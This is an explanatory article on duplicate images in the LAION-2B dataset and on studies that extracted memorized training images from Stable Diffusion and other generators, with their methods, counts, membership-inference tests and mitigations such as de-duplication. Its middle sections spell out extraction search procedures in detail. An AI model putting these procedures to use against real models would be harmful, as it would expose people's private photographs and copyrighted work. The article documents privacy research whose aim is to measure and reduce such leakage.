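# Duplicate images in LAION-2B and the extraction of training images from Stable Diffusion

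## LAION-2B and the first signs that image models copy (2021 to 2022)

LAION-2B is a public list of about 2.3 billion links to images on the web, each with an English caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in March 2022 as the English part of a larger dataset, LAION-5B. That August the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-2B, made their model free for anyone to download. Stable Diffusion usually turns a written prompt into a new picture, but for some prompts it produces a close copy of a picture from its training data. In January 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such prompts to extract training images from it, and in March Ryan Webster and colleagues estimated that about 30% of LAION-2B consists of duplicates. The duplicates may explain the copying, because a model has far more opportunity to memorize a picture it trains on hundreds of times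 than one it trains on once.

### How LAION built the list

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a research network that builds open datasets and models. Its starting point was CLIP, a model that relates images to text. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 but did not release the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues set out in *LAION-5B* (2022) to give researchers outside the large laboratories a similar public dataset.

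They began with Common Crawl, an archive that publishes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. They searched the code of these pages for image links with alt-text, the short description that a screen reader uses in place of the picture. Several hundred cheap cloud machines then downloaded the images. The team discarded tiny files and very short texts, and used CLIP to remove pairs whose text and picture had little to do with each other.

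CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the version LAION used for filtering). The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows, measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on batches of N image-caption pairs, raising the cosine for the N true pairs and lowering it for the N² − N other pairings of an image with a caption. A photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" therefore end up close together, and so do two photographs that look the same.

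LAION kept an English pair if its cosine similarity was at least 0.28, a threshold the team chose by looking at results. Together with a slightly looser threshold for other languages, this removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Of the nearly 6 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion were English, and these make up LAION-2B. The filter scores each pair separately, so a photograph with an accurate caption passes on every page where it appears.

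LAION published the dataset as a table. Each row holds a link, a caption, the image's dimensions, the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content. The images stay on the sites that host them, and their copyright is unchanged. Anyone training on LAION-2B has to download the images, which takes about a week for all of LAION-5B on ten machines. Sites sometimes delete images, so two teams that download the dataset a year apart get slightly different versions. LAION also published CLIP embeddings of the images, which let people search for similar images without downloading them.

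### Why the same picture has many rows

Every customer who licenses a stock photograph gets the same image. Each shop that sells a product shows the same manufacturer's photo, and each outlet that covers a person runs the same press portrait. People also copy pictures they like. *Similarity detection and clustering of images* (2007), a patent application on image search, gives the Mona Lisa as its example of such a picture.

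LAION-2B has plenty of material of this sort. Schuhmann and colleagues published four random English examples, whose captions describe a beach photograph on a spiral notebook, a BMW with decals, a book about Bible study and an angle grinder with its part number. All four seem to come from a shop or a press gallery, though four examples prove little. A seller who prints a beach photograph on notebooks will probably print it on other products too. In *LAION-5B*, LAION's announcement of the dataset, Beaumont (2022) reported that a detector had flagged 6.1% of the English images as watermarked. The detector works best on obvious marks like those of popular stock-photo sites.

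LAION did remove some duplicates. As Beaumont described it, the pipeline used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the links it had already processed, to drop repeated links. This catches a picture that many pages load from one address, but not a copy at a second address, even if the two files are identical. Comparing the files would catch that copy, but not a near-duplicate. Websites resize, recompress and crop pictures and add logos to them, and each of these changes the bytes even though a person would see the same picture.

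Finding near-duplicates therefore requires a measure of visual similarity. *Duplicate Discovery on 2 Billion Internet Images* (2013) explains that such a measure is hard to set because it has to tolerate large variation among copies of one picture without matching pictures that are merely alike. The number of comparisons is also a problem, since 2.3 billion images form about 2.7 billion billion pairs. Both problems could be overcome by 2022. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu, 2022) describes a system at Pinterest that covered 8 billion images. It uses little computation to pick out candidate pairs, then checks them and groups the matches. LAION left the removal of duplicates to its users. In the dataset's documentation, Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates exist and suggest using CLIP embeddings to remove them.

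### How a diffusion model trains on the list

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by removing noise. Its design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The program takes an image and its caption from the dataset. An encoder compresses the image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the latent has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than the original.
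2. The program picks a noise level at random and mixes that much random noise into the latent.
3. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and an encoding of the caption, and predicts the noise.
4. The program compares the prediction with the true noise and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the error.

The quantity that training minimizes is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

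Here $z$ is the latent of a training image, $y$ its caption, $\epsilon$ the added noise, $t$ the noise level and $z_t$ the noisy latent. $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption, which in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP's text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over all images, captions, noises and noise levels. Predicting the noise goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

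To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. It has the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this about 50 times. A decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption used in training, so a user who types a caption from LAION-2B puts the network in nearly the same situation as in training.

The formula also shows how copying can happen. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is mathematically equivalent to predicting the clean image, since anyone who has the noisy image and the noise can calculate the clean image. With a squared error, the best possible prediction of the clean image is an average over all the training images that fit the noisy input and the caption, each weighted by how often it occurs. That average blends many pictures for a caption like "sunset",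 but if a caption always comes with the same picture, the average is that picture.

A network of limited size cannot reach this optimum for billions of images, so it matters which errors training reduces most. An image listed in 1,000 rows contributes 1,000 terms to the average. When OpenAI corrected imbalances in the training data of its generator DALL·E 2, it doubled an image's loss to double that image's influence, which has the same effect as listing the image twice.

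### How often Stable Diffusion met each picture

In one full pass over LAION-2B, a model trains 1,000 times on a picture with 1,000 rows. But Stable Diffusion never made a full pass. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, gives the number of training steps for each stage and a batch size of 2,048 images per step. If that batch size held throughout, version 1.4 trained on these amounts:

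| Stage | Data | Resolution | Steps | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LAION-2B | 256 × 256 | 237,000 | 485 million |
| 2 | LAION-High-Resolution, 170 million images from LAION-5B | 512 × 512 | 194,000 | 397 million |
| 3 | LAION-Improved-Aesthetics, a part of LAION-2B | 512 × 512 | 515,000 | 1,055 million |
| 4 | LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ | 512 × 512 | 225,000 | 461 million |

The first training stage covered about a fifth of LAION-2B, so a picture with a single row had roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing, and a picture with 1,000 rows appeared about 200 times. The second stage went through its smaller dataset a little more than twice. For the third, the developers selected images of at least 512 by 512 pixels that had a high automatic score for attractiveness and probably had no watermark. The model trained more on a picture that passed all these filters than on one included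 only in the first stage, so the number of rows in LAION-2B is an imperfect guide to how often the model trained on a picture.

Stable Diffusion's developers wrote in its model card that they had taken no extra measures to de-duplicate the training data and had observed some memorization of images that were duplicated in it.

### OpenAI's test with DALL·E 2

Researchers had already linked duplicated training data to copying in language models. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a standard training set. Over 1% of the text that language models wrote without a prompt was copied word for word from such data. Models trained on de-duplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often.

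OpenAI ran a comparable experiment on images in 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, because earlier internal versions of the model had sometimes reproduced training images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data, sorted the results by similarity to each caption's training image, and checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred real copies, fewer than one per hundred prompts.

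Nearly all the copied images were simple vector graphics, and every one of them had near-duplicates in the training data. One example was a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, which the dataset also held in versions showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

OpenAI then de-duplicated the whole dataset of several hundred million images. To avoid comparing every pair, it grouped similar images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial on a small part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed some because the two images had been put in different clusters. Clustering the data five different ways raised the figure to 97%. Keeping one image from each group of duplicates removed almost a quarter of the dataset.

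OpenAI had worried that de-duplication would hurt the model, since a set of images of clocks at different hours may teach it something about telling time. So the company trained two models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the de-duplicated data. Human evaluators slightly preferred the second model. It produced no copies when OpenAI repeated the search with 50,000 prompts. A wider search, which compared each output with every image in the training data, also found none.

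This is good evidence that de-duplication works, because the two models differed only in their data. It is weaker evidence about why particular images get copied. Simple graphics are easy to memorize, as OpenAI pointed out, and the copied images were both simple and repeated. Most repeated images were apparently not copied, since duplicates made up almost a quarter of the data but copies turned up for fewer than 1% of prompts. Finding no copies in 50,000 attempts is also compatible with a copying rate of up to about 6 in 100,000, by the statistical rule of three. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment, because neither the model nor the dataset was public.

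### Somepalli's search for copies in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion gave outsiders access to both a model and its training data. In December 2022, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues posted *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. They first trained small diffusion models on sets of faces and flowers, and found that copying was common when the training set was small and became less common as the set grew. They then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4.

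Somepalli and colleagues measured similarity with SSCD, a network built to recognize edited copies of an image. Like CLIP, SSCD turns each image into a list of numbers, but it is trained to distinguish a copy of a picture from another picture of the same thing, which CLIP often fails to do. They took 9,000 random captions from LAION-Aesthetics v2 6+, a selection of 12 million images, and had Stable Diffusion generate a picture for each. They then compared every output with all 12 million images and flagged the 1.88% (about 170 pictures) whose highest similarity score was above 0.5. Some resembled a whole training image, while others shared only a distinctive object or background with one.

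The search covered only 12 million images, about 0.5% of LAION-2B, so it would have missed copies of nearly everything else in the training data. In that respect, 1.88% is too low. But the prompts were captions from the training data, and people who write their own prompts may well get copies less often. The figure is also not comparable to OpenAI's rate of under 1%, because OpenAI counted only copies that a person had confirmed by eye.

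## The extraction of training images from Stable Diffusion (January 2023)

Somepalli and colleagues had counted partial resemblances as well as whole copies. A month later, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), from Google, DeepMind and three universities, applied a much stricter test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate hundreds of pictures for each of 350,000 captions, chosen as the most likely to produce copies, and recovered about a hundred training images almost pixel for pixel. They were concerned about privacy. Other researchers had proposed protecting patients by sharing synthetic medical images instead of real ones, but this protection fails if the model reproduces the scans it was trained on.

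### What counts as extraction

By their definition, an image x is extractable if an efficient procedure that never receives x can use the model to produce a close match x̂. For Stable Diffusion, a close match meant

$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}\;\le\;0.15$$

The $x_i$ are the pixels' colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values (786,432 for a 512 by 512 pixel picture in three colours). The distance is 0 between identical pictures and 1 between an all-black and an all-white one. If every colour value differs by 15% of the full range, the distance is exactly at the threshold.

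The best-known copy is a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. Stable Diffusion produced it from her name alone, although the caption in the training data was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The copy's distance from the training image is 0.031, compared with about 0.02 between a picture and the same picture saved as a medium-quality JPEG.

The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a recognizable picture of Obama, but even the four nearest training images are more than 0.3 away. The model had trained on many photographs of him and generated a new one, so the picture is not an extraction of any particular image. Carlini and colleagues point out that new pictures of a real person can still harm that person's privacy, although their definition of extraction doesn't cover this.

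The formula also leaves out many images that most people would call copies. A mirrored or shifted picture fails because the formula compares pixels in fixed positions. A template copy, which matches a training image except in one region that varies, can also fail. For example, if that region is a carpet filling a fifth of the picture and its colour values change by half the range, that change alone produces a distance of 0.22.

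### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues reported that the training set had 160 million images. They probably meant one of the smaller, high-resolution sets, since the model's first training stage drew on all of LAION-2B. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they compared CLIP embeddings, which hold about 1,500 times fewer numbers. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a high cosine similarity. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, because earlier work on language models had found that repeated text was far more likely to be memorized.

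The researchers generated 500 images for each caption, starting from different random noise each time, for a total of 175 million. To make so many, they used fewer and larger denoising steps, which was about ten times faster but produced somewhat worse images.

The researchers then had to identify likely copies without consulting the training images. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, even for the same caption, so if many of the 500 pictures generated from a caption are nearly the same, the model is probably reproducing something it memorized. To compare two pictures, the researchers cut each into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between tiles in the same position, and used the largest of those distances. Plain pixel distance worked poorly because it averages over the whole picture, and many unrelated pictures share a large grey background. Two different shoes on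 the same grey background match in the corners but not in the middle, so their largest tile distance is high.

The researchers flagged a caption if at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated from it formed a clique, a group in which every picture nearly matches every other. They set this minimum by hand to limit false alarms. They then ranked the flagged pictures by how closely those in each clique matched, and compared them with the real training images.

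Anyone with the model and a list of captions could run the generating and flagging steps, but choosing the right 350,000 captions required access to the training images. The search also took a lot of computation, and Ryan Webster soon found a method that needed much less.

### What the search found

The distance test confirmed 94 copies. The researchers also looked through the 1,000 top-ranked pictures and found 13 more that were clearly near-copies despite a distance above 0.15, for a total of 107. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, as posted in January 2023 (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), lists the same 94 and 13 but gives their total as 109. The version published at the USENIX Security conference that August, which lists the authors in a different order, corrects the sum, but court filings and later papers still repeat 109.

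The researchers could flag 50 of the copies with no false alarms, or all of them with fewer false alarms than copies.

Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, this time counted by pixel distance, though 100 images is less than one in a million of the set. Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58% of the copies, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. The rest were other art and graphics. About 35% of the copied images carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no notice, though the website's terms may have protected them. Several, including the Lotz portrait, had a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author, which Stable Diffusion does not supply.

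### What 94 out of 350,000 means

The search produced a copy that passed the distance test for 94 of the 350,000 most duplicated images, which is 0.027%, or about one in 3,700. This is not the share of the training set that Stable Diffusion memorized, because the search left out more than 99% of the training images.

The 0.027% figure does not measure the chance that an ordinary prompt yields a copy, because Carlini and colleagues used the exact captions of heavily repeated images, which few users would type, and tried each one 500 times. When a caption did yield a copy, at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical, so a user who typed that caption could expect the same image at least 2% of the time, a much higher risk than 0.027%.

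Lawyers for AI companies have divided the number of copies by all 175 million generated pictures, which makes copying look 500 times rarer than dividing by the number of captions. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, called this "just wrong", since the 500 pictures per caption were repeated attempts at the same training image. He also warned against using either rate to draw conclusions about copyright, because the team was looking for private information and wanted a minimum that nobody could dispute.

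The result is a minimum because the researchers tried only the 350,000 captions as prompts, their distance test excludes many recognizable copies, and their clique rule misses captions that only occasionally produce a copy. If a caption produces a copy once in 100 tries, 500 tries will produce about five, and the rule will flag it only about 3% of the time. Somepalli and colleagues' figure of 1.88% is about 70 times higher even though they used random captions, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the similarity measure.

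Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, later recovered memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. They added noise to an arbitrary picture, had the model remove it with an empty prompt, and repeated this cycle 10,000 times. With enough noise per cycle, the picture kept changing until it settled on one scene, sometimes for thousands of cycles. One run settled on a room with a yellow chair and then on a room with a white couch. Online shops use both rooms as templates, pasting different artworks onto the same wall. Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both rooms to duplicates in LAION's data. Sharma and Martiniani checked their finds by searching the web for matching pictures, and did not try to count every memorized image. Their results are therefore further evidence that 94 is too low, but they don't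 provide a better estimate.

The search left out images without duplicates, so it could not show how often Stable Diffusion copies them. Most of the copied images had over 100 duplicates, but the researchers had selected images for being duplicated. Measuring how much duplication raises the risk of copying also requires knowing how many images at each level of duplication the model did not copy.

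### Unusual images, and a comparison with Imagen

Carlini and colleagues also ran a smaller test on images with few or no duplicates. They expected a model to memorize unusual images more easily, so they ranked the training images by their average distance, in CLIP embeddings, from their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion and recovered none.

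This does not show that Stable Diffusion copies such images less often than duplicated ones. At the 0.027% rate of the main search, 10,000 attempts would produce 2.7 copies on average, with about a 7% chance of producing none.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports more success with Imagen, a Google model that was not public, than with Stable Diffusion. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, and none of the three had a duplicate in the data. So a large image generator can copy a picture that appears only once in its training set. Outsiders cannot check this result, because part of Imagen's training data is not public either.

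The researchers also tried the captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images in Imagen's training data, again generating 500 pictures for each, and recovered 23 images. This rate of 2.3% is about 85 times Stable Diffusion's, and they concluded that Imagen memorizes significantly more. But Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most duplicated images, a much less extreme selection. If all 94 of its copies came from its top 1,000, its rate there would be 9.4%, four times Imagen's. The test on unusual images is a fairer comparison, but among the top 500 for each model it found three copies from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion, a difference that could easily be chance.

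Imagen may well memorize more than Stable Diffusion. It has 2 billion weights to Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and it was trained for more steps on a smaller dataset. Carlini and colleagues expected each of these differences to increase memorization, but because the models differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot separate the effects.

### Tests on small models

Training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so the researchers ran controlled experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of those photographs. They then generated about a million images in total, without prompts, and compared each one with the training photographs.

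The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the others. A fixed distance threshold does not work for such small pictures, because any two photographs of a blue sky nearly match. One copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. A picture of blue sky was even closer to its nearest training image, at 0.06, but did not count because it was about as close to many others.

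This yielded 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the collection, from the combined output of 16 models. A single model yields fewer. The researchers extracted 232 and 301 images from two published diffusion models, using a million generated pictures from each. They extracted 150 from the best of five GANs, an older type of generator, although its pictures were as good as those from the diffusion model that yielded 301.

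They then removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of copied images fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. Most of the copying in this experiment therefore did not depend on duplicates that their software could detect.

De-duplicating LAION-2B should help more than de-duplicating CIFAR-10, which had little effect. According to Nasr and colleagues, a typical CIFAR-10 model processes 64 million images in training, so it trains on each of the 50,000 photographs about 1,300 times. Stable Diffusion went through its second-stage dataset only a little more than twice, so a picture there would have needed several hundred duplicates to be used as often. Carlini and colleagues also expected de-duplication to work much better for large datasets, and OpenAI's experiment with DALL·E 2 supports this.

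### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given image was in a model's training data, which can be possible even when the model doesn't reproduce the image. The simplest method uses the training loss, since a model usually predicts the noise better on images it has trained on.

Carlini and colleagues used a stronger method on their CIFAR-10 models. They trained additional models, some with the image in question and some without it, and recorded each model's loss on that image. Then they checked which group's losses were closer to that of the model under attack. This worked best with a moderate amount of noise, because all images are easy to restore with very little noise and hard to restore with too much. At the best setting, they identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, so these models retain detectable traces of far more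 images than anyone can extract from them.

The method's success rate depended heavily on how long the model had trained. Nasr and colleagues report that, at the same rate of false alarms, it found 5% of the training images after the model had processed 5 million images and 99% after 102 million. Duplicates help extraction but hinder this method, because a model trained on one of two identical images has an equally low loss on the other. All the hardest cases were duplicates.

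Results on Stable Diffusion itself are much weaker. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on images from version 1.4's training data and on similar images from outside it. The paper's own method performed best. It rewords an image's caption, generates pictures from the new wordings and measures how much they still resemble the image. It found about 16% of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where random guessing would find 5%. It did much better on groups, ranking a set of 30 training images above a set of 30 outside images more than 95% of the time.

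Qi and colleagues explain why many earlier studies had reported higher success. Some tested models that had just been fine-tuned on a small set of images, which such models memorize strongly. Others took the images outside the training set from a different kind of source, so a method could tell them apart from the training images without detecting membership. Reaching 71% on CIFAR-10 was also easier because the researchers could train additional models for comparison, which would cost many millions of dollars for Stable Diffusion.

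### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about any one image by capping each image's effect on every training step and adding random noise. A number ε sets this limit. Apart from a small probability of failure, adding or removing one image can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller ε means better protection.

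Carlini and colleagues tried training diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which clips each example's gradient and adds noise to limit how much the model can memorize. Training failed even at ε = 50, a setting that gives almost no privacy protection. It also failed when they used only clipping or only noise.

Part of the problem was their set-up. A month later, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, 2023) succeeded at ε = 10 by first training a model normally on public photographs and then privately on CIFAR-10. Their pictures had a Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones as a group, of 9.8, compared with about 3.5 for Carlini and colleagues' ordinary models. An earlier team that trained privately from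 the start had reached only 97.7. Gong, Li and colleagues (*From Easy to Hard++*, 2026) lowered the score without public photographs to 69.0 at ε = 10 and 120.4 at ε = 1, which is still poor for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

Training on public photographs first does not solve the problem for LAION-2B, since the public photographs are the ones that need protecting. The differential privacy guarantee also applies to a single row of the dataset. For a picture with 100 duplicates, the limit on how much the picture can change the probability of any result grows from a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to as much as $e^{100\varepsilon}$, so anyone training with differential privacy would still have to find and remove the duplicates first.

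## Counting duplicates in LAION-2B and testing whether they explain copying (March 2023 to 2026)

Carlini and colleagues' search could not show how much duplication raises the risk of copying. In March 2023, Webster, Simon and colleagues published *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, which counted the duplicates in the whole dataset. They found roughly 700 million in several days, using a computer with 32 GB of memory. The count made it easier to look for copied images, and it soon became clear that Stable Diffusion copies some heavily repeated images but not others.

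### Searching two billion images with 32 GB of memory

The team used the CLIP embeddings that LAION had published. The larger ones have 1,024 numbers per image. At two bytes per number, two billion of them take up about 4 terabytes, over 100 times the computer's memory. The team reduced each embedding to 4 bytes, or about 8 GB in total before overhead, in three steps:

1. A small network compresses the 1,024 numbers to 128.
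2. The program sorts the compressed embeddings into 65,536 groups of similar images and calculates the centre of each group.
3. It subtracts the centre from each embedding and cuts the remainder into four pieces of 32 numbers. It then replaces each piece with the most similar of 256 standard pieces. One byte can record which of the 256 it chose, so four bytes describe the image within its group.

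To find an image's nearest neighbours, the program searches only the few groups with the closest centres.

The network in the first step has to keep similar images close together. Webster and colleagues called their method SNIP (Subset Nearest Neighbor CLIP compression) and trained the network to minimize

$$L_{\text{SNIP}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(E_T(x_T),\,E_I(x_I)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(E_I(x_I),\,E_I(x_{NN})\big)$$

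Here $x_I$ and $x_T$ are the embeddings of an image and its caption, $E_I$ and $E_T$ compress them, and $x_{NN}$ is the image's nearest neighbour among 10 million others. $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's training loss, which is low when matching pairs are close and other pairs are far apart. The first term keeps an image near its caption, the second keeps it near its neighbour, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The first term mainly helps with searching the images by text. For finding similar images, a simpler network trained to reconstruct the original embeddings worked about as well.

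Because the 4-byte versions are approximate, even an image's distance from its own stored version is usually above zero. The team used that distance as a yardstick. They counted y as a duplicate of x if y was among x's nearest neighbours and

$$\frac{|d(x,x)-d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)}<0.01$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the distance from x's 128 numbers to the stored version of y. Suppose x is 0.500 from its own stored version. An image at 0.503 differs by 0.6% and counts as a duplicate, while one at 0.520 differs by 4% and does not. An identical file passes because it has the same stored version as x.

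A fixed cutoff worked poorly because the approximation is more accurate in some groups than in others. If the typical error were 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in another, a cutoff of 0.4 would accept different images as duplicates in the first group and reject identical ones in the second. The relative test can also fail, since two different images may be equally far from x in different directions.

### How many duplicates there are

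Three versions of the search found 625 million, 640 million and 682 million duplicates. The two searches with lower counts used embeddings from a smaller CLIP network, stored in 16 bytes each across four graphics processors. The highest count came from the 4-byte version. Webster and colleagues rounded this count to 700 million, which is 30% of LAION-2B's 2.3 billion images, or about a third with the dataset rounded to two billion.

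The team used the uncompressed CLIP embeddings of 100,000 flagged images to estimate a precision of 0.91 to 0.92, meaning that 8 or 9 in 100 flagged images were not duplicates by this measure. They did not compare pixels, so the estimate includes errors introduced by compression but not errors in CLIP itself, which often gives similar embeddings to different pictures of the same thing.

The search also missed duplicates, which the team expected because they wanted to find many quickly rather than all of them. In a separate test on 10,000 images, the team used uncompressed embeddings and marked about 9,000 as near-duplicates. The paper does not explain how the team chose these images. If they were a random sample, either the test's criterion was much too loose or the search missed most of the duplicates.

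Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, later reported that about 500 million of the duplicates are identical files. This figure is more reliable because identifying identical files requires no judgement about similarity. At least a fifth of LAION-2B is therefore redundant by the strictest standard.

### Heavily duplicated images that Stable Diffusion does not copy

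Webster and colleagues picked 100 of the most duplicated images and had Stable Diffusion generate nine pictures from each one's caption. Checking the results by hand, they found several new exact copies. One was a photograph of Sylvester Stallone with a German caption about a Rocky spin-off, which the model produced from any random starting noise. Other images had many duplicates but never came out as copies, and some outputs fell in between.

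The paper does not report how many images fell into each group. Nine attempts can also easily miss occasional copying, since a caption that produces a copy 5% of the time has only a 37% chance of producing at least one in nine attempts.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence. Majhi and Bagchi took a comparison group of training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorized from the most duplicated part of LAION-2B. They generated one picture for each of 2,365 captions, and only one picture had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to its training image. Because they chose the images as non-memorized, the result does not give a rate of copying. But it shows that thousands of heavily duplicated images are hard to extract, so duplication is not sufficient for copying.

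### Copies that appear after one denoising step

Webster repeated Carlini and colleagues' search on a small scale and noticed that copied images appear after a single denoising step. Normally the network's first prediction from pure noise is a blurry average of many pictures, but for a memorized caption it is already sharp.

Webster turned this into two tests. The first measures how much the network changes the noise in one step:

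$$\text{DCS}(c)=\lVert \sigma\epsilon-D(\sigma\epsilon,c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $\sigma\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $D$ is the network's prediction of the clean image. A high score suggests a memorized caption. The second test needs only the generated pictures. It makes one-step pictures from four starting noises and checks whether their edges are in the same places, since blurry pictures have few clear edges.

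Webster ran the first test on the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images, then ran the second on the 30,000 that scored highest. The second test runs the network four times per caption. Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures per caption, which takes 8,000 runs at a conservative 16 steps per picture, or 2,000 times as many. Including the first test, Webster's search took about 2.1 million runs, about 1,300 times fewer than the 2.8 billion for Carlini and colleagues. These counts exclude the pictures Webster generated afterwards to confirm the copies.

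The search found about as many exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1 as Carlini and colleagues had. It also found template copies, which Webster confirmed by searching LAION-2B for the closest match and masking the region that varied. Some captions produced an exact copy of a training image that belonged to a different caption, and Webster counted those separately:

| Model | De-duplicated training data | Exact copies of the caption's own image | Exact copies of another image | Template copies |
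|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but lists four in the table. The table is probably right, since *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) also reports four exact-copy prompts, along with 215 template prompts, in the list Webster released for this model. There are far more prompts than copied images because many captions lead to the same template.

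The rows are not a fair ranking. For DeepFloyd IF, another openly available generator, Webster tried only 500 prompts that had scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1. Midjourney is a commercial service with secret training data. Webster entered only about 100 prompts by hand, but Midjourney still reproduced images that are in LAION-2B. OpenJourney and RealisticVision are modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1, so they probably inherited most of their copies.

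### Why template copies survive de-duplication

According to Webster, Stable Diffusion 2's developers removed near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of how an image looks. Exact copies nearly disappeared, but template copies were still fairly common.

Many template copies come from online shops. A carpet seller may show the same furnished room hundreds of times, each time with a different carpet. A program that compares whole images treats these pictures as different and keeps them all, so the "de-duplicated" training data still contains the room hundreds of times. Because the captions are also similar, the network's best prediction is an average of many pictures with the same furniture in the same place. The furniture comes out sharp, and the carpet can vary. Webster's counts fit this explanation, since the images behind template copies had relatively few whole-image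 duplicates, although their fixed parts probably had many.

In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) found more evidence by searching the web for pictures that matched Stable Diffusion's output. There were often over 100 with the same layout and different colours. They searched for prompts that produced copies without using LAION-2B, which was no longer available. Starting from a sentence of blanks, they used a language model to suggest words for one position at a time, and favoured words that raised a memorization score similar to Webster's. They then looked for the resulting pictures online. Including Webster's finds, and counting each shared layout once, they listed 151 copied images for Stable Diffusion 1 and 55 for version 2. The ratio between the versions is much smaller than in Webster's table, which has 71 and 4 exact copies, though the *MemBench* totals also depend on how long each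 model was searched.

Comparing each output only with the image that belongs to its caption can easily miss template copies. Majhi and Bagchi found no reliable copies from Stable Diffusion 2 this way, but when they compared the same 1,576 outputs with all the candidate training images, 1,184 matched at least one. Even in version 1.4, most copying may be of layouts. They generated 1,826 pictures with MemBench prompts, and only 39 of them, showing 5 different images, were copies at the pixel level. But their pixel test was strict, and they could use only the 61 source images that were still online.

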